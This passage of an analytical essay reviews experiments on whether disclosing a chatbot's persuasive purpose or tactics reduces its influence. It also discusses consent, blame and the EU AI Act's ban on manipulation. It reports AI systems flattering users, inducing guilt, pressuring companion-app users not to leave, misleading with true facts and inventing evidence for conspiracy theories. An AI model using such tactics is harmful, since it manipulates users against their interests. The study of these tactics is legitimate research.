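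Automatic detection did somewhat better on cruder tactics. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of five tactics, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. For one group, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked whenever a separate AI model detected a tactic. It named the suspected tactic and showed a question to think about, which people could dismiss.

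People who got the dog's warnings followed the chatbot's steering at 53.7% of the points where the researchers measured it, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warnings. At one point, the chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the other option. Half of the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

Three other versions of the warning did not significantly reduce compliance. Two explained the tactics before the conversation, and one made people write a reply to the dog before they could continue. With only 30 people in each group, the differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

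The detector agreed with the researchers' script on about 80% of the chatbot's turns. A detector that never gave a warning would have agreed on 64%, because 18 of the 28 turns contained no scripted tactic. In the successful group, about four in every thirteen warnings came on turns with no scripted tactic. Frequent reminders to be careful may therefore explain some of the effect, whether or not the warnings were right about the tactic.

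Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted tactics. Participants who received the successful warnings did not flag significantly more messages than the others or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. Perhaps the warnings changed their choices without making them more aware of the tactics, or perhaps they saw no point in flagging messages they had already been warned about.

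### How large the reductions are

The table lists the experiments in the order discussed above. An arrow separates the result without the disclosure from the result with it.

| Experiment | People and task | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 people read a message about a policy | An AI wrote it | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 people discussed a dubious belief they held | They were talking to an AI, not an "expert" | No significant difference |
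| Ballot and colleagues | People discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed | They were talking to an AI, not a human | About half as much loss of confidence in the theory |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | 1,500 people in three groups discussed a policy | They were talking to an AI | Shift of 12.6 → 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, purpose | The same experiment | The chatbot's aim, method and instructions | Shift of 12.6 → 6.3 points |
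| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 people discussed politics | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade; some also learned which side this one was on | 48% less change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 people in four groups discussed an economic misconception they held | The chatbot was biased against their party | 28% less correction |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 people in five groups chose a book | Which books the chatbot was promoting | 61.2% → 55.5% chose a sponsored book (not significant) |
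| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 people in four groups discussed a personal conflict | The chatbot may flatter them | Less trust, but no significant change in their view of the conflict |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 people asked for advice | The chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives | Shift of 15.3 → 3.3 points |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150 people in five groups planned a trip and a presentation | The name of each suspected tactic | 71.7% → 53.7% compliance |

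To calculate a percentage reduction, we subtract the shift with disclosure from the shift without it, then divide the result by the shift without disclosure. This gives (12.6 − 6.3) ÷ 12.6 = 50% for the purpose disclosure in the British experiment and (15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 15.3 = 78% for DISARM.

This assumes that the chatbot caused the whole shift seen without disclosure, which may be wrong. In the DISARM experiment, people discussed statements that they had rated as unlikely to be true and felt unsure about. When people give an unusually low rating, their next rating tends to be higher even if nothing happens in between. Nobody rated the statements twice without talking to the chatbot, so we don't know how large this drift was. If it was 3 points, the chatbot caused only 12.3 of the 15.3 points, and the disclosure removed 12 of them, or nearly all of the chatbot's influence.

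The 48% in the American experiments is harder to interpret because it is an average of percentages. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each combination of warning and topic or type of appeal, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a warning reduces a shift from 4 points to 2 on one topic and from 16 points to 12 on another, the reductions of 50% and 25% average 37.5%, but the total shift falls by only 30%, from 20 points to 14.

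The estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.06 points, which is only 24% of the average change of 8.42 points without a warning. That percentage has its own problem, because the two averages weight the topics differently. It is safer to say that the warnings clearly reduced persuasion than that they cut it in half.

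The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a relative drop of 9%. They reduced the effect of the sales pitch by 17%. When the chatbot described every book neutrally, 26.8% still chose a sponsored one, so the pitch added 34.4 points, and the warning and labels removed 5.7 of them.

### When the AI makes the disclosure itself

The companion app discloses its own tactic to the user, whereas in these experiments the disclosure came mainly from the researchers or the interface, often when the chatbot had been instructed not to reveal what it was doing. The British participants even read that the chatbot would not admit it. They learned both that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it would hide this, and either fact could have made them more wary.

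If secrecy caused most of the loss of influence, an AI that announces its own aim might lose much less. Admitting its aim could even make it more persuasive, because people may assume that a speaker who admits a motive is honest about everything else. On the other hand, an admission from the AI itself is harder to dismiss than a banner that looks like legal small print.

No published experiment seems to have tested a chatbot that announces its own tactic and then uses it. The persuasive bookseller with the labels probably comes closest. It had no instructions to hide its intent, and everyone saw labels on the books it was promoting, though many people did not connect the labels with its advice. Its influence fell by less than the chatbots' influence did in the political experiments, but books differ from politics in many other ways. The warning also still came from the researchers rather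 than from the chatbot.

An AI can try to shape how users understand a disclosure. Some of the bookselling chatbots, for example, presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality. A fixed card can't do this, and the chatbot in the British experiment didn't know who had read one. An AI that makes its own disclosures could choose their timing and wording, and respond to any suspicion they caused. It might turn "My operator earns more if you stay" into "I'm telling you this because you deserve honesty," giving users another reason to like it.

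A direct test would be simple. One group would get the announcement from the chatbot, another would get it in the same words from the interface, and a third would not get it. The chatbot would then use the same tactic on everyone. Some of the people who got the announcement from the interface would also learn that the chatbot had instructions to deny it, to separate the effect of disclosure from that of exposing a secret.

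The existing experiments suggest different predictions for different parts of the app's announcement. Telling the user about the operator's profit, a form of purpose disclosure, should make her more sceptical of any argument for staying. But "I'll miss you", like flattery, gives her no argument to refute, so she may think less of the assistant and still find it hard to leave.

She will also hear the announcement every night, whereas the experiments with purpose and tactic disclosures measured people's reactions in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as users get used to the message. After a few weeks, she could come to hear "I will now say I'll miss you, because that makes people stay" as a routine part of saying goodnight.

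## Whether the influence that survives disclosure is argument or manipulation

Chatbots usually still change people's minds after a warning, though often by less. A good argument should also persuade people who have been warned, so the remaining influence doesn't prove that manipulation works when it is disclosed. For example, a cyclist who learns that a helmet company paid for an advert may still be right to accept the crash-test results in it.

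Influence that a warning removes was not necessarily manipulation either, because suspicious people may reject sound evidence. Some did so when they were warned about ChatGPT's political bias, which made it less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced political persuasion, but they leave open whether warnings would also weaken persuasion that benefits people. Defaults raise a similar problem, since people may keep a default out of inertia or because they take it as advice.

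An AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they know it is trying to. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in such theories for at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the procedure with variations. Participants described a theory they believed, and the AI argued against it with evidence. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points among people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so disclosure may have reduced the effect by more than these averages suggest. But at least half of the effect very probably survived, as we would expect if the AI was giving people good evidence.

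### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers randomly assigned the models strategies such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points towards the model's position, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to each user added less than half a point on average.

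Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

This is less reassuring because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Under the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

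One of the methods was a good example of indifference in Klenk's sense. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. Replies were not selected for giving good reasons, so Klenk should call the result manipulative. Yet in the open-source models, the procedure also slightly increased the number of factual claims, most of which were presumably still true. Selecting replies only for persuasiveness may therefore still give people reasons, because reasons are persuasive.

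Facts seem to matter in elections too. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. The conversations moved people by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this influence also survived a form of purpose disclosure.

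Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada and Poland, and chatbots that did not use evidence persuaded people less. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand, who worked on both this research and the British experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims."

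### Are the claims accurate and fairly selected?

An obvious way to tell argument from manipulation is to check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate. This test is most useful on accounts that treat manipulation as trickery, such as Noggle's, because a false claim gives people a faulty belief. A one-sided selection of true claims can also mislead them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked AI models to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by about 11 points with two versions of GPT-4o and by 5 points with a version instructed to be truthful. They call this paltering, using true statements to mislead. A chatbot might truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens,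 without mentioning that there is no evidence of the one under discussion.

A chatbot could include every relevant fact and still mislead users by how it presents those facts. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how AI models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them.

The accuracy test can also make false claims look more important than they are. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, more of its claims were inaccurate, but it was no more persuasive. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason they persuade. A chatbot that fails the test may still persuade mostly through its true claims.

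A stricter standard of fairness also has a problem, because advocates don't have to argue both sides. A defence lawyer presents one side of a case, and the jury knows it. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose likewise tells users that it is arguing one side, but not what it left out, so they can't tell how far to discount what it said.

Checking a transcript for manipulative tactics won't show what changed someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to influence people.

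### Does the effect vanish without the reasons?

Researchers can also remove the evidence and arguments from a conversation and see what influence is left. This removal test suits theories in which manipulation bypasses reasoning or works by non-rational means. If a chatbot is just as persuasive without giving reasons, its influence must come from something else, such as warmth, guilt or an air of authority.

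In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade one group without using evidence or reasoning. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the usual effect. They told the AI to inform another group rather than persuade them. It did much less to build rapport, but belief fell by 11.6 points. Most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic when asked what had persuaded them, though people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

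These results are good evidence that a chatbot can persuade people mostly by argument, but they don't show that the remaining 3.8 points were manipulation. The AI still told people that their theory was false, and it can be reasonable to take the word of a source that seems well informed. Some of the change may not have been influence, since in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

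The AI replaced the evidence with more stories and more appeals to empathy. For example, it asked people who suspected a plot behind the 9/11 attacks to think of the victims. The comparison is therefore between two styles of persuasion, and a chatbot that used neither facts nor stories might have had a different effect.

An argument can also be good without many facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories about two events that had just happened, when there was not yet much evidence against the theories. The AI could still have given people a reason for doubt, such as how little anyone knew at that point.

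The removal test's biggest flaw is that false reasons can pass it. A chatbot that persuades people with invented statistics will lose its influence if someone removes them. The test can show that people responded to apparent reasons, but someone still has to check whether those reasons were good.

### Does the method work as well for false conclusions?

Good reasons should favour true conclusions over false ones, at least on average. If a chatbot can persuade people of true and false conclusions equally well, its success is no sign that it gave them good reasons. This falsehood test fits Gorin's account, on which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. It also gives some evidence of indifference, because a system that argues for anything on request does not choose its conclusions for their merits.

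Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no general advantage for the truth when GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, 91% of which a fact-check rated as false. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But the AI moved more people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory (16%) than when it argued for one (7%).

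With a simple instruction to use only accurate arguments, the AI still lowered belief in a theory by 11.0 points when it argued against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it was supposed to argue in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue in favour, it did not really do so, and sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Where it did argue in favour, it was still only 64% as persuasive as the AI without this instruction.

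In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against them even when instructed to support them. A model's training can therefore make it better at promoting truths than falsehoods, even if its users can't tell the difference.

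In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions with definite answers, on science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed some of the questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. The truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. When participants did not learn whether their answers were correct, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people often got wrong, so participants had little to check the arguments against. But flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which suggests that the arguments alone did not explain the persuasion.

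Honest persuasion can look worse than it is when the same method would work equally well for a falsehood. A juror who convicts someone because of a forged letter may reason as well as one who convicts because of a genuine letter. The forger has manipulated the juror, but a prosecutor who produces an equally convincing genuine letter hasn't manipulated anyone. Similarly, a chatbot that argues honestly against a conspiracy theory is not manipulative just because a dishonest chatbot could argue for the theory with equal success. The falsehood test is also hard to apply to many political questions, such as whether to raise a tax, because people disagree about which answer is right.

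### Do people endorse the change after a full debriefing?

Fishkin's definition of manipulation depends on what a person would accept under good conditions for thinking. A debriefing test is meant to create those conditions by telling people everything about the influence, including which claims were false and what the chatbot left out. The test is also useful on the hidden-influence view, because it reveals anything that was still hidden during the conversation.

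After the conversations in favour of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the experiment that used GPT-4o without safeguards, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In another experiment, one participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for this with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the correction.

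In the experiment with the four newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory, but the effect of arguing against one survived them. We would expect this if people had acquired good reasons from the arguments against a theory and mostly bad ones from the arguments for it.

However, a debriefing can itself be persuasive. After the corrections, belief in the theory fell below its starting point, so they did more than cancel the earlier influence. The second conversation either gave people new reasons to doubt the theory or made them overcorrect. People who learn that someone has tried to manipulate them may also reject a sound argument out of annoyance.

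Manipulative influence can also survive disclosure. People sometimes go on believing a claim after learning that the evidence for it was invented, and they may be too proud to admit that a chatbot fooled them. Most of the shoppers who had decided to keep a book still wanted it after they learned how a chatbot had promoted it. They may have endorsed their choice or just become attached to it.

### Two explanations of the same six points

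In an invented example, a city council uses a chatbot to win support for closing the street outside a school to cars. Users' average support rises from 50 to 62 out of 100 when they know nothing about the chatbot's purpose or tactics, but only to 56 when both are fully disclosed.

One possible explanation is that the chatbot persuades people entirely by argument. It gives them accurate, fairly selected evidence that the closure would prevent accidents, and this evidence justifies a 12-point change. Users who know what the council wants trust the evidence only half as much, so their views change by 6 points. Argument would then account for both the 6 points that remain and the 6 that disclosure removed.

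Another explanation is that the same evidence accounts for only 6 of the original 12 points, and guilt accounts for the other 6. The chatbot also says, "I'd hate to think your drive to work matters more to you than a child's life," which is unfair because people may oppose the closure for other reasons. In this case, users who know the chatbot's purpose dismiss its evidence as propaganda but still feel guilty, so the influence that remains after disclosure comes from guilt.

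The overall results are the same under both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could repeat the fully transparent conversation with different groups and apply the four tests.

| Test | If the remaining 6 points are argument | If the remaining 6 points are guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: check the chatbot's claims | The claims are accurate and fairly selected | The claims are accurate and fairly selected |
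| Removal: take out the evidence but leave everything else | Support does not rise | Support still rises by 6 points |
| Falsehood: argue, without false claims, for closing a street where this would prevent no accidents | Support hardly rises | Support still rises by about 6 points |
| Debriefing: explain everything again a week later | Support stays at 56 | Support returns to 50, if the guilt has worn off |

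The accuracy test can't distinguish the explanations, because the chatbot's evidence is equally good in both and the accusation is not a factual claim about the street. The other tests can, but real results would probably be less clear. Guilt might also make people pay more attention to the evidence, so if support rose by 2 points without the evidence, we couldn't simply attribute 2 points to guilt and 4 to argument. An average of 6 points could also come from a 12-point change in half the users and no change in the rest.

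Even clear results would not settle whether the council had manipulated anyone, because accounts of manipulation differ. On the hidden-influence view, it has not manipulated users under either explanation, because they understand what the chatbot is doing. Noggle could count making users feel guilty as manipulation, because their guilt is a faulty response to an unfair accusation. For Klenk, the answer would depend on how the council chose its messages. If it tried hundreds and kept whichever raised support most, he would call the chatbot manipulative even if it persuaded people entirely by argument.

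The British experiment on purpose disclosure produced almost the same numbers, with disclosure reducing the shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, using the instructions that had proved most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' research. Much of the remaining 6.3 points therefore probably came from the chatbot's factual claims. But the same instructions had made some of the most persuasive models in the earlier research less accurate, so some of those claims may have been wrong.

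## Whether disclosure excuses the influence: consent, blame and the rules for AI

A company whose chatbot makes people feel guilty might tell its critics that it disclosed everything to users and that users are adults. This defense depends on the moral claim that full transparency makes an influence acceptable. The claim is most plausible when people have asked for the influence.

### People who ask to be influenced

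Open-label placebos, which Cohen cites as a method that still works when disclosed, also show that disclosure can make a method acceptable. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. One group took pills for three weeks, and the other took nothing but saw the researchers just as often. The researchers told everyone that the pills contained no medicine and that placebos had relieved the condition in earlier studies. At the end, 59% of the people who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

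The participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may reflect disappointment in one group or politeness in the other. Whatever the exact size of the difference, a doctor who passes off a sugar pill as a drug lies to her patient, even if he feels better afterwards. If she tells him the truth, he can decide for himself whether to try the pill.

People also arrange influences for themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a harsher arrangement in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that would return their money after six months if they passed a nicotine test and give it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers opened an account, but the whole group that received the offer was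 about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a group that received no offer. A surprise test after a year found a similar difference. Most of these smokers evidently did not want anyone to use their fear of loss, which is a reason to ask people first.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) used it in *Framing Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity Among Overweight and Obese Adults*, a trial with 281 people who had a goal of 7,000 steps a day. Some earned $1.40 for each day they reached the goal. Others started each month with $42 and lost $1.40 for each day they missed it, which comes to the same amount. Over 13 weeks, people who could lose money reached the goal on 45% of days, compared with 35% for those who could earn it and 30% for those with no money at stake. All of them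 had volunteered and knew how the payments worked.

An AI fitness assistant could do the same thing with words. Suppose a user tells it, "I keep skipping my runs. Until the race in May, make me feel what I'd lose by staying in." On a wet evening the assistant replies, "If you skip tonight, you lose a 23-day streak." Noggle might count this as manipulation if the streak comes to matter more to the user than it should. But she seems to have no reason to complain, because she chose both the aim and the method.

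The patients, the smokers and the runner all knew about the influence and agreed to it. A neighbour who tells you that he is going to play the drums at midnight hasn't asked your permission. Similarly, a doctor who dropped a sugar pill into a patient's coffee and told him so as he drank it would be as candid as Kaptchuk, but the patient would still have a grievance because he hadn't agreed to it.

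Like the neighbour, the companion app that says "I'll miss you" does not ask the user whether it may try to keep her from leaving. Her staying can't count as permission for the tactic, because it is the result the tactic was meant to produce.

A better reply is that she agreed when she installed the app. People download companion apps because they want affection. Her consent may well cover the words "I'll miss you", but it is less clear that it covers using them to stop her from leaving. Theatregoers accept that a play will try to make them cry, but they have not agreed to let the cast plead with them when they get up to leave.

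Asking for consent also matters to people who would have gone along anyway. In an experiment by Gerver and colleagues, participants who had refused nudging mostly kept the preset donation, but they resented it.

### What makes the permission count

A user should give permission before the influence begins, while she can still think about it calmly. The companion app says "I'll miss you" almost immediately after its announcement, so she has no time to refuse. The runner, by contrast, gave her instructions on an afternoon when she was not trying to get out of a run.

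Permission should also be specific. European data protection law requires this of consent to the use of personal data, and the same reasoning applies to influence. Someone who lets an assistant use her fear of losing a streak to get her running hasn't agreed to let it use that fear to sell her a premium subscription. She also hasn't agreed to let it shame her about her weight, even if shame would motivate her more reliably.

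The same law gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. This right is harder to apply to influence, because people often authorise influence to bind themselves. The runner knows she will want to withdraw her permission on a wet evening, and an assistant that stopped as soon as she complained would be no use to her. One solution is to let her cancel at any time but have the change take effect the next morning. That seems reasonable for a remark about a streak, but much less so for anything that could hurt her overnight, such as repeatedly urging her to run on an injured ankle.

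Finally, the user should be able to endorse the arrangement on reflection. If she looks back in June and wishes the assistant had left her alone, something was wrong with the arrangement, even though she agreed to it at the start. Fishkin's definition of manipulation uses a similar test.

An assistant should not use this condition as a substitute for asking. A company could easily persuade itself that users would, on reflection, be grateful for a little pressure. OpenAI addresses this temptation in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who is about to send an angry email and may regret it. The model may raise considerations that help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.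 Similarly, the fitness assistant may ask the runner whether she wants it to be tougher, but it should not assume that she does.

### Consent obtained by the same methods

But a company can manipulate people into consenting. Websites already do this when they ask to track visitors. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that moving the "reject" button off the first page of a consent notice raised the share of people who agreed by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 40 people took part, but most web users would find the result plausible.

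A chatbot has more ways to get consent than a web page does. A companion chatbot could say, "It would mean so much to me if you let me tell you how I feel." If the user agrees out of guilt, her consent is flawed in the same way as her decision to stay for another half hour at bedtime. Asking her to consent to the way it asks for consent would only raise the same problem again, because the chatbot could use guilt to get that consent too.

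Repeated requests can also wear users down until they consent. An app that asks every night for permission to be "more open about missing you" may get a yes on the tenth night from someone who refused nine times. If it then never asks again, it treats that yes as final after treating each refusal as temporary.

The objection is serious, but it applies to consent in general. Patients sometimes agree to operations because a surgeon has rushed or frightened them, and the usual response is to regulate how surgeons ask. A similar rule for AI would forbid a system from using a tactic to get or keep permission for that tactic. The fitness assistant could tell the runner that she will lose her streak if she stays in, but not that she will lose it if she turns off the reminders. The rule would also forbid asking repeatedly after a refusal, because nagging is itself a method of influence.

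This rule does not help a user who already believes she owes her AI companion loyalty, because she may still give permission calmly, specifically and sincerely. Even if she decides away from the app, no procedure can guarantee that her decision won't be affected by the very influence she is deciding whether to allow.

### Blaming someone who was warned

Suppose the user of the candid companion app has not authorised anything. She stays up talking to it, oversleeps and misses a job interview. On one view she has only herself to blame, because the app told her what it was doing and she could have closed it.

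This view has some merit. Victims of coercion usually have an excuse, but Klenk notes that people commonly assume manipulated people act of their own free will. Cohen adds that openness normally increases a person's agency. He quotes Aristotle, who thought it absurd to take credit for one's noble acts while blaming one's base ones on pleasant things. If a friend of the user had been relying on her to get that job, he could fairly be annoyed with her.

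But the user's share of the blame does not reduce the operator's. A man who dares a drunk friend to drive home can't defend himself by saying that the friend was an adult who knew the risk. The friend is at fault for taking the risk, but the man is still at fault for encouraging him. Likewise, the operator is at fault for trying to profit from the user's carelessness with her own evening.

Wood goes further with his remark that the lack of deception in manipulative adverts is "more appalling than reassuring", which suggests that openness can make manipulation worse. One reason to think so is that someone who announces a tactic and uses it anyway doesn't care whether others object, while someone who hides it at least acknowledges that they would. Openness can also be a sign of power, since a company may explain how it manipulates people because it is confident that they won't leave.

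These are good reasons to think badly of the company, but they don't show that its users are worse off. If two companion apps both exploit their users' guilt but only one announces this beforehand, that app's users have a chance to log off before it starts, while the other's are kept ignorant. Anyone who had to use one of the apps would be sensible to choose the candid one. So Wood is right not to feel reassured, but it doesn't follow that candid manipulation wrongs people more than secret manipulation does.

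In the British experiment on chatbots that argued for policies, people thought worse of the campaign when they knew the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that these people also rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had seen only an AI label. The label alone had no such effect. So a company can't assume that people will forgive what it admits. However, some participants may have been condemning the chatbot's instructions to hide its aim.

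A warning can help a company more in court than in public opinion. American cigarette packets have carried health warnings since 1966. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* that the federal law on these warnings blocked some of smokers' claims that companies had failed to warn them, though smokers could still sue for fraud. An operator that expects lawsuits therefore has a legal reason to disclose its tactics, whether or not disclosure helps users resist them.

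### How confessing changes the adviser and the client

Disclosure can also affect how the person disclosing behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the people whose advisers earned more from high estimates learned how their adviser was paid.

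Advisers who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when nobody disclosed this incentive, and about $24 when they knew the other person would be told about it. People estimated about $6 below the disclosed advice and about $3 below the undisclosed advice, but the larger discount did not make up for the extra $4. With disclosure, their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than people who knew nothing about the incentive.

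Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate strategically because he expects the client to discount what he says. He may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate because the client has had fair warning. In the second explanation, the adviser behaves worse because he believes that disclosure excuses the influence.

Disclosure may make the people who run a chatbot feel entitled to pressure users, though presumably not the chatbot itself. A product team that would be ashamed to secretly deploy a goodbye message that pressures users to stay might approve it once the legal department added a disclosure. The strategic explanation could apply to the software itself. If an operator trains a chatbot on the behaviour of users who have read a warning, and rewards it for keeping them online, training will favour whatever keeps them there despite the warning.

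Clients can find it harder to reject an adviser's recommendation when he discloses a conflict of interest than when he hides it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain (2013) had people choose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who gained if they chose the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because they felt pressure to help him once they knew what he wanted. In later work, the same researchers described another source of pressure, which they call insinuation anxiety. This is the worry that rejecting advice from someone who has just admitted a conflict of interest may look like accusing him of corruption.

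Whether people feel this way about a chatbot is an open question. Many participants in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues were polite to a bot that had begged them not to go, which suggests that some would. Users might even take "My operator earns more if you stay" as a request for help, especially if they have grown fond of the assistant and imagine that its survival depends on the money.

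Sah and colleagues also found ways to relieve the pressure. People complied less when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when they could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. With the companion app, the disclosure comes from the app itself, the user has to decide while still talking to it, and she can't get the half hour back. An operator that wanted its disclosure to protect people could put it in a weekly email, with a link for turning off emotional farewells.

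Disclosure can improve advisers' behaviour too. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't avoid theirs, because the experimenters decided how to pay them. But a companion app's operator could choose to charge a flat monthly fee, for example, and then it would have no nightly earnings to disclose.

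### Openness under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation and sets separate duties to inform people. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

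The European Commission's *Recital 29* page gives the Act's explanation of the ban. The recital covers techniques that people do not consciously notice, but also cases in which they are aware of a technique and "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist" it. It mentions virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces as technologies that might make such influence easier. An operator could argue that people who know everything about an influence are fully informed, so nothing has impaired their ability to make an informed decision, but the recital undermines this argument. Recitals do not create obligations by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

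Lawyers' summaries often make the ban sound narrower than it is. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes it as concerned with covert influence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as targeting AI that manipulates people without their noticing, though it acknowledges that the recital also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist. The recital's wording rules out treating secrecy as a requirement, although covert influence may be the typical case.

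Openness still counts in an operator's favour. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether a system is open about its objectives, according to DLA Piper (2025). They also treat labelling deep fakes as a way to lower the risk of harmful deception. Wiggin's *EU AI ACT* lists users' consent as another relevant factor. The ban doesn't require intent to deceive, so an operator whose chatbot learned its tactics in training can't escape the ban by saying it never planned them.

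The recital gives consent a more definite role in medicine. It exempts lawful treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, when practitioners follow medical standards, for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. A clinic that used an AI to encourage patients who had agreed to it would have a good claim to this exemption. The recital also exempts "common and legitimate" commercial practices, including advertising, if they comply with other laws, but it does not make consent a condition.

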